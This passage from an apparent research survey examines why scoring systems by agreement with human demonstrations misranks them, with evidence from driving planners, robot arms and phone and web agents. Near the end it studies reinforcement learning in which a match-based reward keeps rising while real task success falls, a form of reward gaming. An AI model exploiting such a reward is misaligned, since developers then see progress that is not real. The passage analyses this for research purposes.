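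Having several acceptable actions doesn't matter much for a learner that copies the demonstrator. If the demonstrator varies between equally good actions, the learner's shortfall still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. It shrinks more slowly, at about 1/√n, only when the demonstrator varies between better and worse actions.

The two-list example falls outside this theorem because neither of the learner's policies describes a demonstrator who always gives S. If we add the policy "always give S" to the collection, likelihood maximisation selects it at once, since it gives every demonstration a probability of 1. The two papers therefore differ over which assumption suits real demonstrators, and neither measures that. The habits of people who fill in an airline's form may well be simple enough to model, but this is harder to believe of people who write mathematical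 proofs. Foster and colleagues leave a thorough study of demonstrators outside the known collection to later work.

### Telling wants from errors

For an evaluator, it also matters whether the demonstrator was right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether behaviour alone could ever show this. They model a person's behaviour, which is all an observer sees, as the result of a reward function and a planner. The reward function specifies how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

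Any behaviour is provably compatible with any reward function, because a person's planner (the process that turns what they want into actions) might produce that behaviour whatever they want. Further observation can't reveal which reward function is theirs, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot rule out such an absurd planner by preferring the simplest explanation, because simplicity favours the absurd ones. One is that the person wants nothing and acts this way regardless. Another is that the person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds. A third is that they want to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fail. Each takes hardly more words to state than the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic account must also describe human goals and biases.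 This argument is less rigorous than the one-line proof, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one.

One explanation of people's behavior is that they always want exactly what they do. Under this explanation, the reward function assigns 1 to the person's own action and 0 to any other. An agreement score has the same form, so using it to measure how well a system serves the person assumes that the person never errs and would accept no alternative.

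Most tests supply information about what the demonstrator wanted. Leung and colleagues could call the swipe in the phone test a mistake because the task was written down. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, and their theorem implies that these have to come from outside the recorded behaviour. That is a minor problem when the task is to book a flight under $800, but a more serious one when the recorded preference is itself the standard. An annotator who keeps choosing the longer of two answers may value detail or may be mistaking length for quality, and the choices fit both explanations.

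### From learning to scoring

These theorems are about learners, which can choose their answers, whereas an evaluator has to judge whatever answers the system gave. Joshi and colleagues give an example with two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one rule only 0 is correct, under another both are, and the demonstrator always answers 0. A learner can answer 0 every time and be right under both rules. A system that always answers 1 is always wrong under the first rule and always right under the second, but its agreement score is zero either way. Rules can therefore be very easy to learn from demonstrations that can't show whether a given system's answers are correct. The evaluator could train a learner and compare the system with it, but the learner would only be another demonstrator with one answer per case.

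The impossibility results carry over better. In the medical example, a system that always recommends waiting could be perfect or dangerous, and the doctor's records would be the same either way. Any score computed from those records and the system's answers must therefore also be the same.

Learning to answer correctly can also be easier than learning to match the demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues consider a rule that accepts every answer to every question, so no learner can be wrong. Suppose there are 2m equally likely questions, each with two possible answers. The demonstrator picked an answer to each question by tossing a coin and always gives that answer. At least half of the questions are new to a learner that has seen m demonstrations, and it matches the demonstrator on half of these, on average. Its expected agreement score is therefore at most 75%, although all its answers are correct.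 The agreement ceiling is 100%, because the demonstrator is perfectly consistent, but a learner can reach it only by memorising arbitrary choices.

An evaluator who can check answers has a far easier job than a learner and doesn't need to know the rule. Checking the system's answers in 400 randomly chosen cases gives its accuracy to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence, however many correct answers each case has. The ε^(−ℓ) sample requirement therefore applies to training a system from demonstrations, not to testing one with a checker.

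One inequality that Foster and colleagues prove on the way to their main theorem applies to scoring directly:

system's success rate ≥ demonstrator's success rate − share of recordings the system fails to match in full

When a system repeats the demonstrator's run exactly, it gets the same result, provided that the live environment responds to each action as it did for the demonstrator. If demonstrators finish 98% of their tasks and a system matches every step of 90% of the recordings, the system finishes at least 88% of the tasks when acting on its own. Unlike Yang and colleagues' bound, this one doesn't depend on the number of steps or include a factor for unfamiliar situations. It is useful only where tasks leave little choice. The flawless system that picks at random between good options matches hardly any recordings in full, so the bound guarantees nothing about it.

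All of this theory relies on a known collection of candidate rules or policies, and much of it treats answers as simply right or wrong. Joshi and colleagues' general result allows for better and worse answers, but *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026), which studies learners that answer cases one at a time, lists graded answers among its open questions.

Hanneke and colleagues' guarantees must also hold for the least helpful demonstrator possible, and real demonstrators are probably more varied than a doctor who never waits. Suppose waiting is safe and the doctor waits with one patient in ten. Fifty records then have a 99.5% chance of including at least one patient with whom the doctor waited. Anyone who knew that the doctor never errs, and that waiting is safe either for everybody or for nobody, could conclude from that record that waiting is always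 acceptable. An agreement score doesn't use this evidence because it compares each recommendation only with the record for the same patient, so a system that always recommends waiting would score about 10%.

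## Driving and robot experiments that compare imitation error with performance

Driving researchers can measure how often an agreement score misranks real systems. They compute each planner's displacement error, its distance from the human path, on recorded drives. Then they let the planner drive in a simulator and count its completed routes and collisions. If the planners with the lowest displacement error also drive best, the error is a good substitute for a driving test.

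A correlation coefficient measures how closely two such rankings agree. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Since a smaller error should mean better driving, a reliable error measure should have a strongly negative correlation with driving quality.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) trained 45 models to steer a car in the simulator CARLA. The demonstrator was a program that knew the exact map and the position of every car and pedestrian. The researchers compared each model's squared steering error on recorded drives with the share of 25 trips it completed. The correlation had an absolute value of only 0.39. Leaving out the half of the models with the largest errors probably weakened it. Still, developers mostly need to choose among the better models.

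Two of the models had similar imitation errors, but one crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. A single large mistake in a bend can end a trip but barely change the average error over hours of recordings.

Displacement error is a poorer guide to driving ability when the recordings are easy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *iPad* that about 75% of the situations in nuScenes, a popular collection of real drives, are simple straight driving. A car going straight at 40 km/h will probably be 11 metres further on in a second, so a planner can predict its path well without any information about the road. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, report that Li and colleagues matched the best displacement errors on nuScenes with a small network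 that knew only the car's own speed and acceleration. On Bench2Drive, a simulated test full of hazards, a planner of this kind finished none of its routes. Displacement error did expose its weakness on these harder recordings, where it scored 3.64 and no other planner in Guo and colleagues' comparison exceeded 1.96.

### When the rankings run in opposite directions

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found a negative relationship between offline and online scores on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The offline score measures how close an eight-second plan comes to the human path. The online score comes from 15-second simulations and rewards progress, comfort and safe distances, with heavy penalties for causing a collision or leaving the road. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher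 is better.

| Planner | Offline score | Online score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 42 | 92 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 38 | 77 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 80 |

The rank correlation across the six planners is −0.77. PDM-Open, which has the best offline score, is a small network that receives the route's centre line and the car's own motion but no information about other cars. IDM is a formula more than twenty years old that makes the car accelerate towards a target speed and brake for the vehicle in front. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth, its offline score rose from 38 to 48 and its online score fell from 77 to 54.

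The online score is also flawed. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced the nuPlan benchmark, reports the same pattern but warns that the simulated traffic also follows a version of IDM, which may favour the IDM planner. That can't fully explain IDM's lead, because it also beats the four learned planners when the other cars simply repeat their recorded movements. PDM-Closed has a more obvious advantage, since it chooses between plans with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's own. The human driver's path scores only 80, partly because the simulator sometimes steers the car off that path.

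Dauner and colleagues also added a learned correction to PDM-Closed that changes only the part of each plan more than two seconds ahead. The simulator uses only the first two seconds to steer, so the car drives as before. The online score stayed at 92, while the offline score doubled from 42 to 84.

### Two causes

In one of Dauner and colleagues' scenes, IDM chooses a different lane from the human driver but stays safely on the road, so it scores badly offline and well online. PDM-Open plans to follow the human's lane and scores well offline, but once it drives for itself, its small errors compound until the car leaves the road.

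IDM loses points because the test accepts only one path. PDM-Open fails for a different reason, which is that it plans well from the positions the human driver reached but badly from those its own errors lead to, and the recordings don't contain those positions. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a driver who always keeps near the centre of the road, so a model trained on the recordings gets no examples of recovering from the edge. Even a test that listed every acceptable path for each recorded situation would fail to detect this weakness.

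The two problems also interact. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that once a car has strayed a little from the path the human took, following that path may no longer be possible or even desirable.

Displacement error can correlate weakly with driving quality because it compares driving with a single reference, or because the recordings lack situations that the demonstrator's normal driving would not produce. Researchers can isolate the first effect by keeping the recorded situations and changing the scoring rule. They can isolate the second by keeping the rule and adding the missing situations.

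Codevilla and colleagues added such situations by including drives in which random disturbances had pushed the car off its line, and the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.54. It rose to 0.77 with images from two extra cameras, which faced 30 degrees to the left and right. This is as high as the correlation between two of their online measures, the share of trips completed and the distance driven between infractions. Using a single reference probably mattered little in their experiment, because the demonstrator was a program with fixed habits and the models received instructions such as "turn left at the next intersection".

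The altered version of PDM-Closed isolates the effect of the scoring rule instead. The car's positions and actions stay the same, so the 42-point rise can only come from how the offline test scores the plan. Sun and colleagues also changed only the scoring rule when they judged whether each plan added a danger, as did Waymo with its score based on human raters, which a later section describes.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

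NAVSIM, a test built from nuPlan's recordings, makes this change of rule on a large scale. A planner receives the sensor data from one recorded moment and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A program then simulates a car following the path, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score does not include the distance from the human's path:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

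NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a stationary object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. TTC is 0 if the car would ever be less than a second from a collision at its current speed and heading. C is 0 if the car brakes, accelerates or turns too sharply. EP measures progress along the route as a fraction of what PDM-Closed could safely achieve.

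A plan that breaks no rule and makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 4 + 2) / 12 = 0.92, which researchers report as 92. In the earlier example of an obstacle in the middle of the road, a plan can earn full marks by swerving left or right, whichever way the human went, but a plan that drives into the obstacle earns at most half.

Researchers call NAVSIM an open-loop test because the planner gets no feedback on the results of its plan. But NAVSIM's score is closer to a measure of the plan's outcome over four seconds than to a measure of agreement with a demonstrator. If the score predicts driving performance well, that supports offline testing, not scoring by agreement.

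The human driver still affects the test, because every situation comes from the human's drive and the second version waives a penalty if the human broke the same rule.

### How well NAVSIM predicts driving

Wang and colleagues compared published NAVSIM scores with published results on Bench2Drive, in which planners drive 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive's driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. Of 15 planning methods, eight had both scores. These are the rank correlations:

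| NAVSIM score | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Full score | 0.90 |
| Progress (EP) | 0.83 |
| Staying in the drivable area (DAC) | 0.71 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions (NC) | 0.45 |

The reported correlation between displacement error and performance is −0.36 across seven methods, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The seven published pairs of numbers actually give −0.14. Both values have the desired negative sign, but the relationship is too weak to be useful.

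The figures 0.90 and −0.36 are only roughly comparable, because the two groups share just three methods and the driving scores use different rules for slow driving. The shared methods, UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt, have displacement errors of 0.73, 0.82 and 0.92, respectively. Their driving improves in the same order, so displacement error ranks them exactly backwards, while NAVSIM ranks them correctly.

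Correlations from only eight methods are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98 for the full score and from about −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions. The data therefore don't establish that progress predicts driving better than collision avoidance does. The collision scores range only from 97.8 to 99.5, which makes a strong correlation harder to find. The same model's driving score can also differ by about five points between runs, which is more than the gap between some methods.

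SafeDrive ranks third overall on NAVSIM, with the best scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to cautious driving, which barely lowers the score in a four-second test. Over a whole route, however, a slow car may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time.

Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison using 20 versions of their planner, saved at different points in its training. They scored each version offline against Bench2Drive recordings and online by letting it drive. The overall offline score and the progress score correlated positively with driving performance, but the scores for collision avoidance, time to collision and comfort correlated negatively.

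Guo and colleagues suggest that the collision scores mislead because the other cars in the offline simulation can't react. They attribute the comfort result to Bench2Drive's many hazards, which require hard braking. They also report a negative correlation for displacement error, which would mean that versions closer to the demonstrator drove better. But they describe this result as consistent with earlier criticism of displacement error, so the direction of the relationship isn't clear. Versions of one planner tend to resemble each other, so 20 of them provide less evidence than 20 separate designs would.

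### How many other paths would do

Displacement error penalizes good paths that differ from the human's, which matters more if such paths are common. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, searched for them. For each recorded scene, they bent and stretched the human's path in thousands of ways and scored the results with NAVSIM's simulator. About 49% of the paths earned full marks and 34% scored zero.

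They then kept paths that scored at least 95, passed further safety checks and differed from one another by at least 0.25 m on average. They found such paths in 95,998 scenes, about 27 per scene. In 55% of these scenes, at least one alternative outscored the human driver. The best alternative beat the human by 4.65 points on average.

This experiment isolates the effect of the single reference, since every path starts from the same recorded position. At a spacing of 0.25 m, many of the 27 paths must be small variations on one manoeuvre, which a displacement error would hardly penalise. On the other hand, the search only deformed the human's path, so it may have missed other manoeuvres. A higher score than the human's also may not mean better driving. Where the human scored below 95, the lost points almost always came from slow progress alone, and the driver may have had a reason for going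 slowly that the formula doesn't account for.

Rao and colleagues also trained a planner on several good paths per scene. It scored 94.42 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.78 for one trained only on the human's path. The gain is small and may partly come from training towards the test's scoring formula. Their finished planner also outperformed comparable systems in HUGSIM, a simulator in which the planner's driving affects its later inputs. They didn't compare training targets there, so the lead could come from other parts of the design.

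### Driving models that can't turn

Planners that do well on NAVSIM can still drive poorly, so the single reference is not the only problem with offline tests. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM's turns, the models' plans succeeded 86% to 95% of the time. When the same models drove through turns in three realistic simulators, they passed only 9% to 68%, even under a more lenient rule. The recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%.

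Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles. More often, the car ran off the road. Inside junctions, one model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path 2% to 3% of the time when it started from the human's positions, and 12% of the time when it drove on from its own.

Gao and colleagues then turned the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction, which made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. In another experiment, they rotated the plans for 71 failed turns, typically by less than 2 degrees, to correct the car's heading error. This turned 36 of the failures into passes, compared with three for rotations of the same size in a random direction.

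NAVSIM leaves out these errors. Each of its situations lies on or near the human's path, so a model never has to recover from a bad heading caused by its own driving.

Training on such situations helps, at least in part. Gao and colleagues started with a model designed only to keep a car in its lane. Training it on recorded drives raised its pass rate in one simulator from 19% to 51%. They then let it drive, had a teacher label the situations it got into, and trained it on those labels, which raised the rate to 76%. Training on artificial errors was less useful. After practising recovery from deliberate pushes, the model recovered from 23 of 27, compared with 14 for a version trained for equally long without them, but it was no better at turns it drove undisturbed.

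### Offline scores as a first filter

Dauner and colleagues advise against using open-loop scores as a main indicator of planning performance, but they don't show that such scores are useless. Testing one planner in the CARLA simulator takes hours, so a team with a hundred versions can use a quick offline test to decide which ones to run there.

How well offline error identifies the best driving model depends on how the error is measured. Codevilla and colleagues simulated a developer choosing the model with the lowest offline error from a small set, in 12 comparisons. Choosing by squared error found the best driver in six of them, while choosing by how often the steering was off by more than a tenth of the correct angle found it in ten.

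Offline scores also seem to work better among similar systems. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which offline error and driving failures followed a regular curve as researchers gave one family of models more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different designs. This is consistent with how agreement scores are calculated, since they rank systems correctly if all the systems choose among the acceptable actions in the same proportions.

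A score that works as a filter is less reliable for choosing the best model, and it may correlate strongly with one driving test but not another. The four leading models in Gao and colleagues' study score between 88.6 and 91.7 on the second version of NAVSIM. In AlpaSim, one of the three simulators, their order is exactly reversed on turns, with the lowest scorer passing 54% and the highest only 9%. In HUGSIM, the highest scorer on NAVSIM is also the best at turning. Models tend to do best in the simulator their developers used, which may explain part of the reversal.

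### Robot arms and multimodal actions

Researchers who train robot arms on human demonstrations keep some demonstrations out of training and measure how far the robot's chosen movements are from the human's. They call this measure validation loss. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the study behind the robomimic benchmark, compared six learning methods on five simulated and three real tasks. It found that results depend on when training stops, because the robot is trained to match the demonstrations but evaluated on whether it finishes the task.

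Competent people's actions in the same situation can be multimodal, meaning that they fall into distinct groups. A regression policy, which learns to give the single action with the smallest squared error, may then average the groups and choose a useless action. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps, so different noise can lead to different actions. When diffusion policies outperformed regression, many researchers suspected that the reason was their ability to represent several groups of actions.

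*Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that learns from rewards instead of demonstrations and starts midway between several equally good goals. A policy limited to one cluster of actions barely moves because the opposite directions cancel out, while a diffusion policy heads for one of the goals.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, doubt that this explains results on realistic tasks. They compared regression with flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, on 28 benchmarks. Earlier comparisons had often given the newer method a better neural network, so they used the same networks for both. The difference in performance mostly disappeared. Flow policies outperformed regression by more than 5% on only a few tasks, which required high precision, such as inserting one part into another.

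They also looked for multimodal actions directly. Where two choices should be equally good, they drew many actions from a flow policy and found a single cluster each time. They then had the robot carry out the average of 64 sampled actions, which should have ruined performance if the policy had been choosing between distinct groups of actions. But the success rate fell only from 80% to 76% on the Tool-Hang task, and by two points on two other tasks.

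In a third test, Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with recordings of a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. Flow policies still did better, by 72% to 64%, and the paper concludes that variation between demonstrators is not enough to explain their advantage. But the gap fell from 20 points with the human data to 8 with the recordings. Some of the advantage may well have come from handling human variation, although the recordings could differ from the human data in other ways.

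The researchers attribute the flow policy's advantage to how it computes its action. They built a policy that makes a first guess and then corrects it, with noise added to the guess only during training. This policy always gives the same action in the same situation, so it can't represent several groups of actions. On the hardest of four sets of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the flow policy and 78.0% for the better regression policy. Versions with only the noise or only the second step didn't match the flow policy.

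Pan and colleagues agree that regression predicts an action in between when the same situation really does appear with conflicting actions. They argue that this is rare in practice, because a robot's observations are so detailed that two demonstrations seldom start from nearly the same one. A policy can then learn different actions for slightly different observations.

Diffusion policies don't always preserve variety in the data. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), a robot had to rotate a T-shaped block, and half the demonstrations pushed it clockwise and half anticlockwise. In each of the ten training runs, the policy settled almost entirely on one direction, which varied between runs.

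Which side is right matters little for scoring. A policy that always pushes clockwise may finish every task, but it will disagree with half of these demonstrations. Its success shows that a policy needs only one good action, even if other actions are also good.

Validation loss fails to predict performance in Pan and colleagues' experiments for another reason. Their regression, flow and two-step policies had the same validation loss but different success rates. The policies differed in how plausible their actions remained in situations unlike the demonstrations, and testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't measure this.

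## Computer-use agents scored by matched clicks and by finished tasks

Researchers use both offline and online tests for agents that operate phones and websites, as they do for driving planners. The offline test needs a rule for when two actions count as the same, because a click either hits the recorded button or misses it, while a planned path can be close to the human driver's without matching it exactly.

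### From a recorded session to a test

To match a step in Mind2Web, an agent must pick the same page element as the worker and the same operation, which is a click, a menu choice or typed text. For menu choices and typed text, the value, such as "New York", must also match. Pages have more than 1,000 elements on average, so agents rarely match by luck.

Deng and colleagues tested several models on 252 errands kept out of training. The model with the highest step accuracy matched 52.0% of steps but reproduced only 13 errands in full. A smaller model matched 50.3% of steps and reproduced 18. *AgentBench* (2023), which tested language models on the same recordings, adopted step accuracy as its main measure because even the best models reproduced fewer than 10% of errands. Such low figures are hard to interpret, since a flawless agent with two good options at each step would also reproduce very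 few errands.

AndroidControl does the same for phones. For *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024), 20 annotators recorded 15,283 tasks in 833 apps over a year. Each annotator operated a real phone from a desktop browser and typed a short description before every action, such as "set the hours to 6". Every step therefore comes with two instructions, one for the whole task ("add an alarm for Saturday mornings at 6") and one for the step.

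The step instruction removes most of the choice, so scores are higher when agents have it. An agent that knows only the task might open the clock app in several ways, but an agent told to set the hours to 6 has little else to do. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o, with a second model to locate buttons, matched 57.0% of steps when it knew only the task and 78.4% when it had the step instruction. Some of that gap comes from the difficulty of planning and some from the penalty for choosing another good route, but the two scores aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

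Two people rarely touch the same pixel, so the rule for matching clicks has to allow some difference. Some researchers accept any click within a fixed distance of the recorded one. Yang and colleagues object that buttons vary greatly in size, so they compare the element nearest to the click with the recorded element. For typed text, their training reward accepts an answer that shares enough words with the recording, so "flights to Rome" would be accepted in place of "cheap flights to Rome". *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* requires an exact match.

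The rule for matching elements can change an agent's score. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that its agent's element accuracy and task success on Mind2Web rose by 8% on average, with no change in the agent's choices, under a looser rule that compared an element's type and text as well as its identification number. This rule can accept the wrong button, since a shop's page may have twenty that read "Add to basket". It also gives no credit for a different route, so it corrects only the most trivial mismatches.

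### Errors in the recordings

Yang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of AndroidControl's steps have the wrong action type or the wrong coordinates. They used Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a language model that reads images, to check whether the recorded actions in 500 steps sampled by earlier researchers matched the annotators' own descriptions of them. They dropped the 102 steps that failed and called the remaining 398 AndroidControl-v2. They describe this work as correcting errors, but they did not relabel the dropped steps. In Mind2Web, they kept the recorded actions and had the same model rewrite the history of earlier steps from symbols into ordinary sentences.

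The check compares what an annotator described with what the same annotator did, so it can catch a tap stored in the wrong place even if the best route is unknown. It can't catch a useless swipe that the annotator both described and made. It also depends on Qwen3-VL reading the screen correctly. If the model misread a crowded screen, it would have dropped a good step, and the remaining test would be easier for related models, including those Yang and colleagues built from the Qwen family.

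Another result is hard to reconcile with the 20% figure. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, an agent that always followed the step instruction correctly would match about 80% of them. Yet *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning* reports that an agent called UI-TARS-72B-SFT matched 95% of the original steps when given step instructions. The agent may have learned the recordings' habitual errors in training. The matching rules, which leave out steps that open an app, may also have been more lenient, or the true error rate may be well below 20%. If it is 20%, the bound from the arithmetic of agreement scores becomes very weak, because a score of 57% would guarantee only that 37% of an agent's actions were acceptable.

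### Checking the finished task

*AndroidWorld* (2024) scores the result instead. Its 116 tasks run in 20 real apps on an emulated phone. If the task is to text Jane that you'll be there, a program checks the phone's stored data to see whether the message was sent, regardless of how the agent reached the messaging app. Each task starts from a prepared state, and the program fills in names, numbers and dates at random. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that only these details vary, while the apps' appearance and the data in them stay the same.

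Yang and colleagues gave agents at most 20 steps per task and required them to announce that they had finished. One task would not start, which left 115 tasks.

Online-Mind2Web applies the older test's idea to 300 tasks on 136 live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) had people judge the runs and found that agents succeeded far less often than their developers had reported on an earlier live test. Yang and colleagues used two language models as judges. Each judge listed a task's key requirements, selected the relevant screenshots and decided whether the agent met every requirement. Their largest model finished 19.3% of the tasks according to one judge and 36.7% according to the other, so an outcome score also depends on the judge.

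### Equal step accuracy, unequal results

GUI-Libra is the name of both a training method and the models that Yang and colleagues made with it. Because they ran many agents on both recorded steps and AndroidWorld, their results show how far apart two agents with the same step accuracy can be:

| | GPT-4o with UGround | GUI-Libra-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps matched, given only the task | 57.0% | 57.3% |
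| Right action type | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| Right position | 58.7% | 68.2% |
| Steps matched, given the step instruction | 78.4% | 85.9% |
| AndroidWorld tasks finished | 42.6% | 25.2% |

GPT-4o finished 49 AndroidWorld tasks and GUI-Libra-3B finished 29, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The two tied on recorded steps, though with 398 steps each score is uncertain by about five points. Even so, the recorded-step results gave no reason to expect GPT-4o's large lead on AndroidWorld, and GUI-Libra-3B was ahead on step instructions.

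GPT-4o decides what to do and describes the button, and a second model, UGround, finds it on the screen. GUI-Libra-3B is a single small model that does both jobs. Its training data included recordings from AndroidControl, so it could have learned how those annotators liked to do things. GPT-4o may have lost points for good actions that the annotators did not choose, or it may recover better from its own mistakes, which an offline test can't measure. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

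The software around the model also affects success rates. When Yang and colleagues added a written summary after each step, AndroidWorld success rose from 27.0% to 36.5% for one model and from 30.4% to 39.1% for another. Laboratories also get different results for the same model. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) report 32.8% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B in *GUI-Shepherd*, about twice the 16.5% that Yang and colleagues measured. That gap is nearly as large as the one between GPT-4o and GUI-Libra-3B, which were tested in the same laboratory.

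Step accuracy ranked agents reasonably well overall. Across the 17 systems for which Yang and colleagues give both scores, the rank correlation between matched steps and finished tasks is 0.79. The agent that matched the fewest steps (36.4%) also finished the fewest AndroidWorld tasks (3.5%). But six systems matched between 56% and 60% of steps and finished between 25% and 43% of tasks, and within this group, agents that matched more steps did not tend to finish more tasks. A developer could use step accuracy to discard a poor agent but not to choose among those six.

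### Partial verifiability

Yang and colleagues call a reward *partially verifiable* if a match shows that an action was valid but a mismatch doesn't show that it was invalid. They illustrate the problem with a single screen on which an agent can take the recorded action, a valid alternative or an invalid action that ruins the task:

| | Recorded action | Valid alternative | Invalid action | Step accuracy | Success |
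|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Second agent | 40% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The second agent has twice the step accuracy but fails five times as often. If the rows describe two finished systems, this is the same problem as in the earlier example with actions A, B and C. The problem is more serious if they describe the same agent before and after training, because the change would count as progress under a training program that rewards matches.

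### When matching becomes the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Doing this on live apps requires a running phone or browser for every attempt, so many developers instead reward the model for matching recordings. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a click inside the recorded element's outline as a "verifiable" reward, but warn against assuming that such rewards are complete or impossible to game.

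Yang and colleagues have the model attempt each recorded step eight times. An attempt earns nearly all of the available reward if its action type, text and position match the recording, and only a small amount for correct formatting if they don't. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If three attempts match, the other five become less likely, whether they were mistakes or good alternatives.

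The researchers compared this training with and without a penalty for differing from the starting model, which had already learned to imitate recordings. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The training reward rose about equally in both cases, but without the penalty, performance on AndroidControl's test steps and on AndroidWorld got worse as the reward kept rising, and the model's choices became less varied.

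AndroidControl also counts matches, yet the model's score dropped there. If the only problem were a conflict between matching people and finishing tasks, the model should have kept matching people on new screens. Part of the decline must therefore come from ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training recordings at the expense of its performance elsewhere.

The results for the 3-billion-parameter model show how much was at stake:

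| Strength of penalty | AndroidControl steps matched | Mind2Web steps matched | AndroidWorld tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.5% | 32.0% | 13.0% |
| None | 49.8% | 43.8% | 21.7% |
| 0.001 | 55.8% | 42.7% | 25.2% |
| 0.01 | 51.5% | 43.4% | 21.7% |
| 0.05 | 49.8% | 41.4% | 20.0% |

Rewarding matches without a penalty raised the number of finished tasks from 15 to 25. A light penalty added four more, and a heavier one erased that gain. Four tasks out of 115 is a small difference, so the course of training is better evidence for the penalty than these final scores. A developer who chose the penalty strength by AndroidControl scores would have picked the best agent, while one who used Mind2Web scores would have chosen no penalty.

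Yang and colleagues also tested versions of their 3B and 7B models saved during training. The correlation between step accuracy on AndroidControl and success on AndroidWorld was 0.89 for versions trained with the penalty and 0.63 for those trained without it. The rank correlations were 0.83 and 0.53. Their significance figures imply about 14 versions in each group. With so few, a gap between 0.89 and 0.63 could arise by chance about one time in ten, and versions saved from the same training run are not independent. Pooling the two model sizes may also strengthen both correlations if the larger model is better on both benchmarks. The penalty probably makes step accuracy more informative, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

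### Why staying close to the start should help

Every action is a match, a valid alternative or an invalid action, so the three probabilities add up to one. If the share of valid alternatives stays fixed, matches can rise only when invalid actions fall, and step accuracy measures real improvement. Training without a penalty on drifting can also raise the score by replacing valid alternatives with the recorded action, which gains nothing, or by replacing many valid alternatives with a few more matches and some new errors, as in the example of the two agents. The penalty limits how far the share of valid alternatives can move and keeps the agent closer to the screens it would have reached before.

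Yang and colleagues prove a limit on the average probability of valid alternatives:

valid alternatives ≤ d + √(ε/2)

Here d is the starting model's average probability of not taking the recorded action, and ε is the largest KL divergence allowed on any screen. With ε = 0.02, the square root is 0.1, so training could add at most ten points to d. But the starting 3B model failed to match about 55% of AndroidControl's steps, which puts the limit at roughly 65%, so the share of valid alternatives could still change substantially. A second bound, on how far the agent strays from the recorded screens, divides by the probability of the rarest screen in the recordings, and with tens of thousands of different screens it is too large to be useful. The proofs give a reason why a penalty should help, but they can't be used to predict how well step accuracy will track success in practice.

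Yang and colleagues trained models with the same kind of reward on a simpler task, in which the model reads a description of a button and only has to click on it. This task has one right answer and no later steps. Scores on two separate tests rose together and stayed up. Their correlation was about 0.98 without a penalty and lower with one. We would expect this if the trouble in longer tasks comes from alternative right answers and accumulated errors. Both tests were offline, though, so the experiment does not show how matching relates to finished tasks.

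### Punishing uncertain mismatches less

A trainer can also reduce the punishment for mismatches that may be harmless. Yang and colleagues estimate this from the eight attempts at each step. If most of them match the recording, they treat the remaining attempts as probable mistakes and punish them fully. If few match, the step may well have several good answers, so the punishment is lighter. For their 4B model, they multiply it by

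0.5 + 1.5 × (share of attempts that match)

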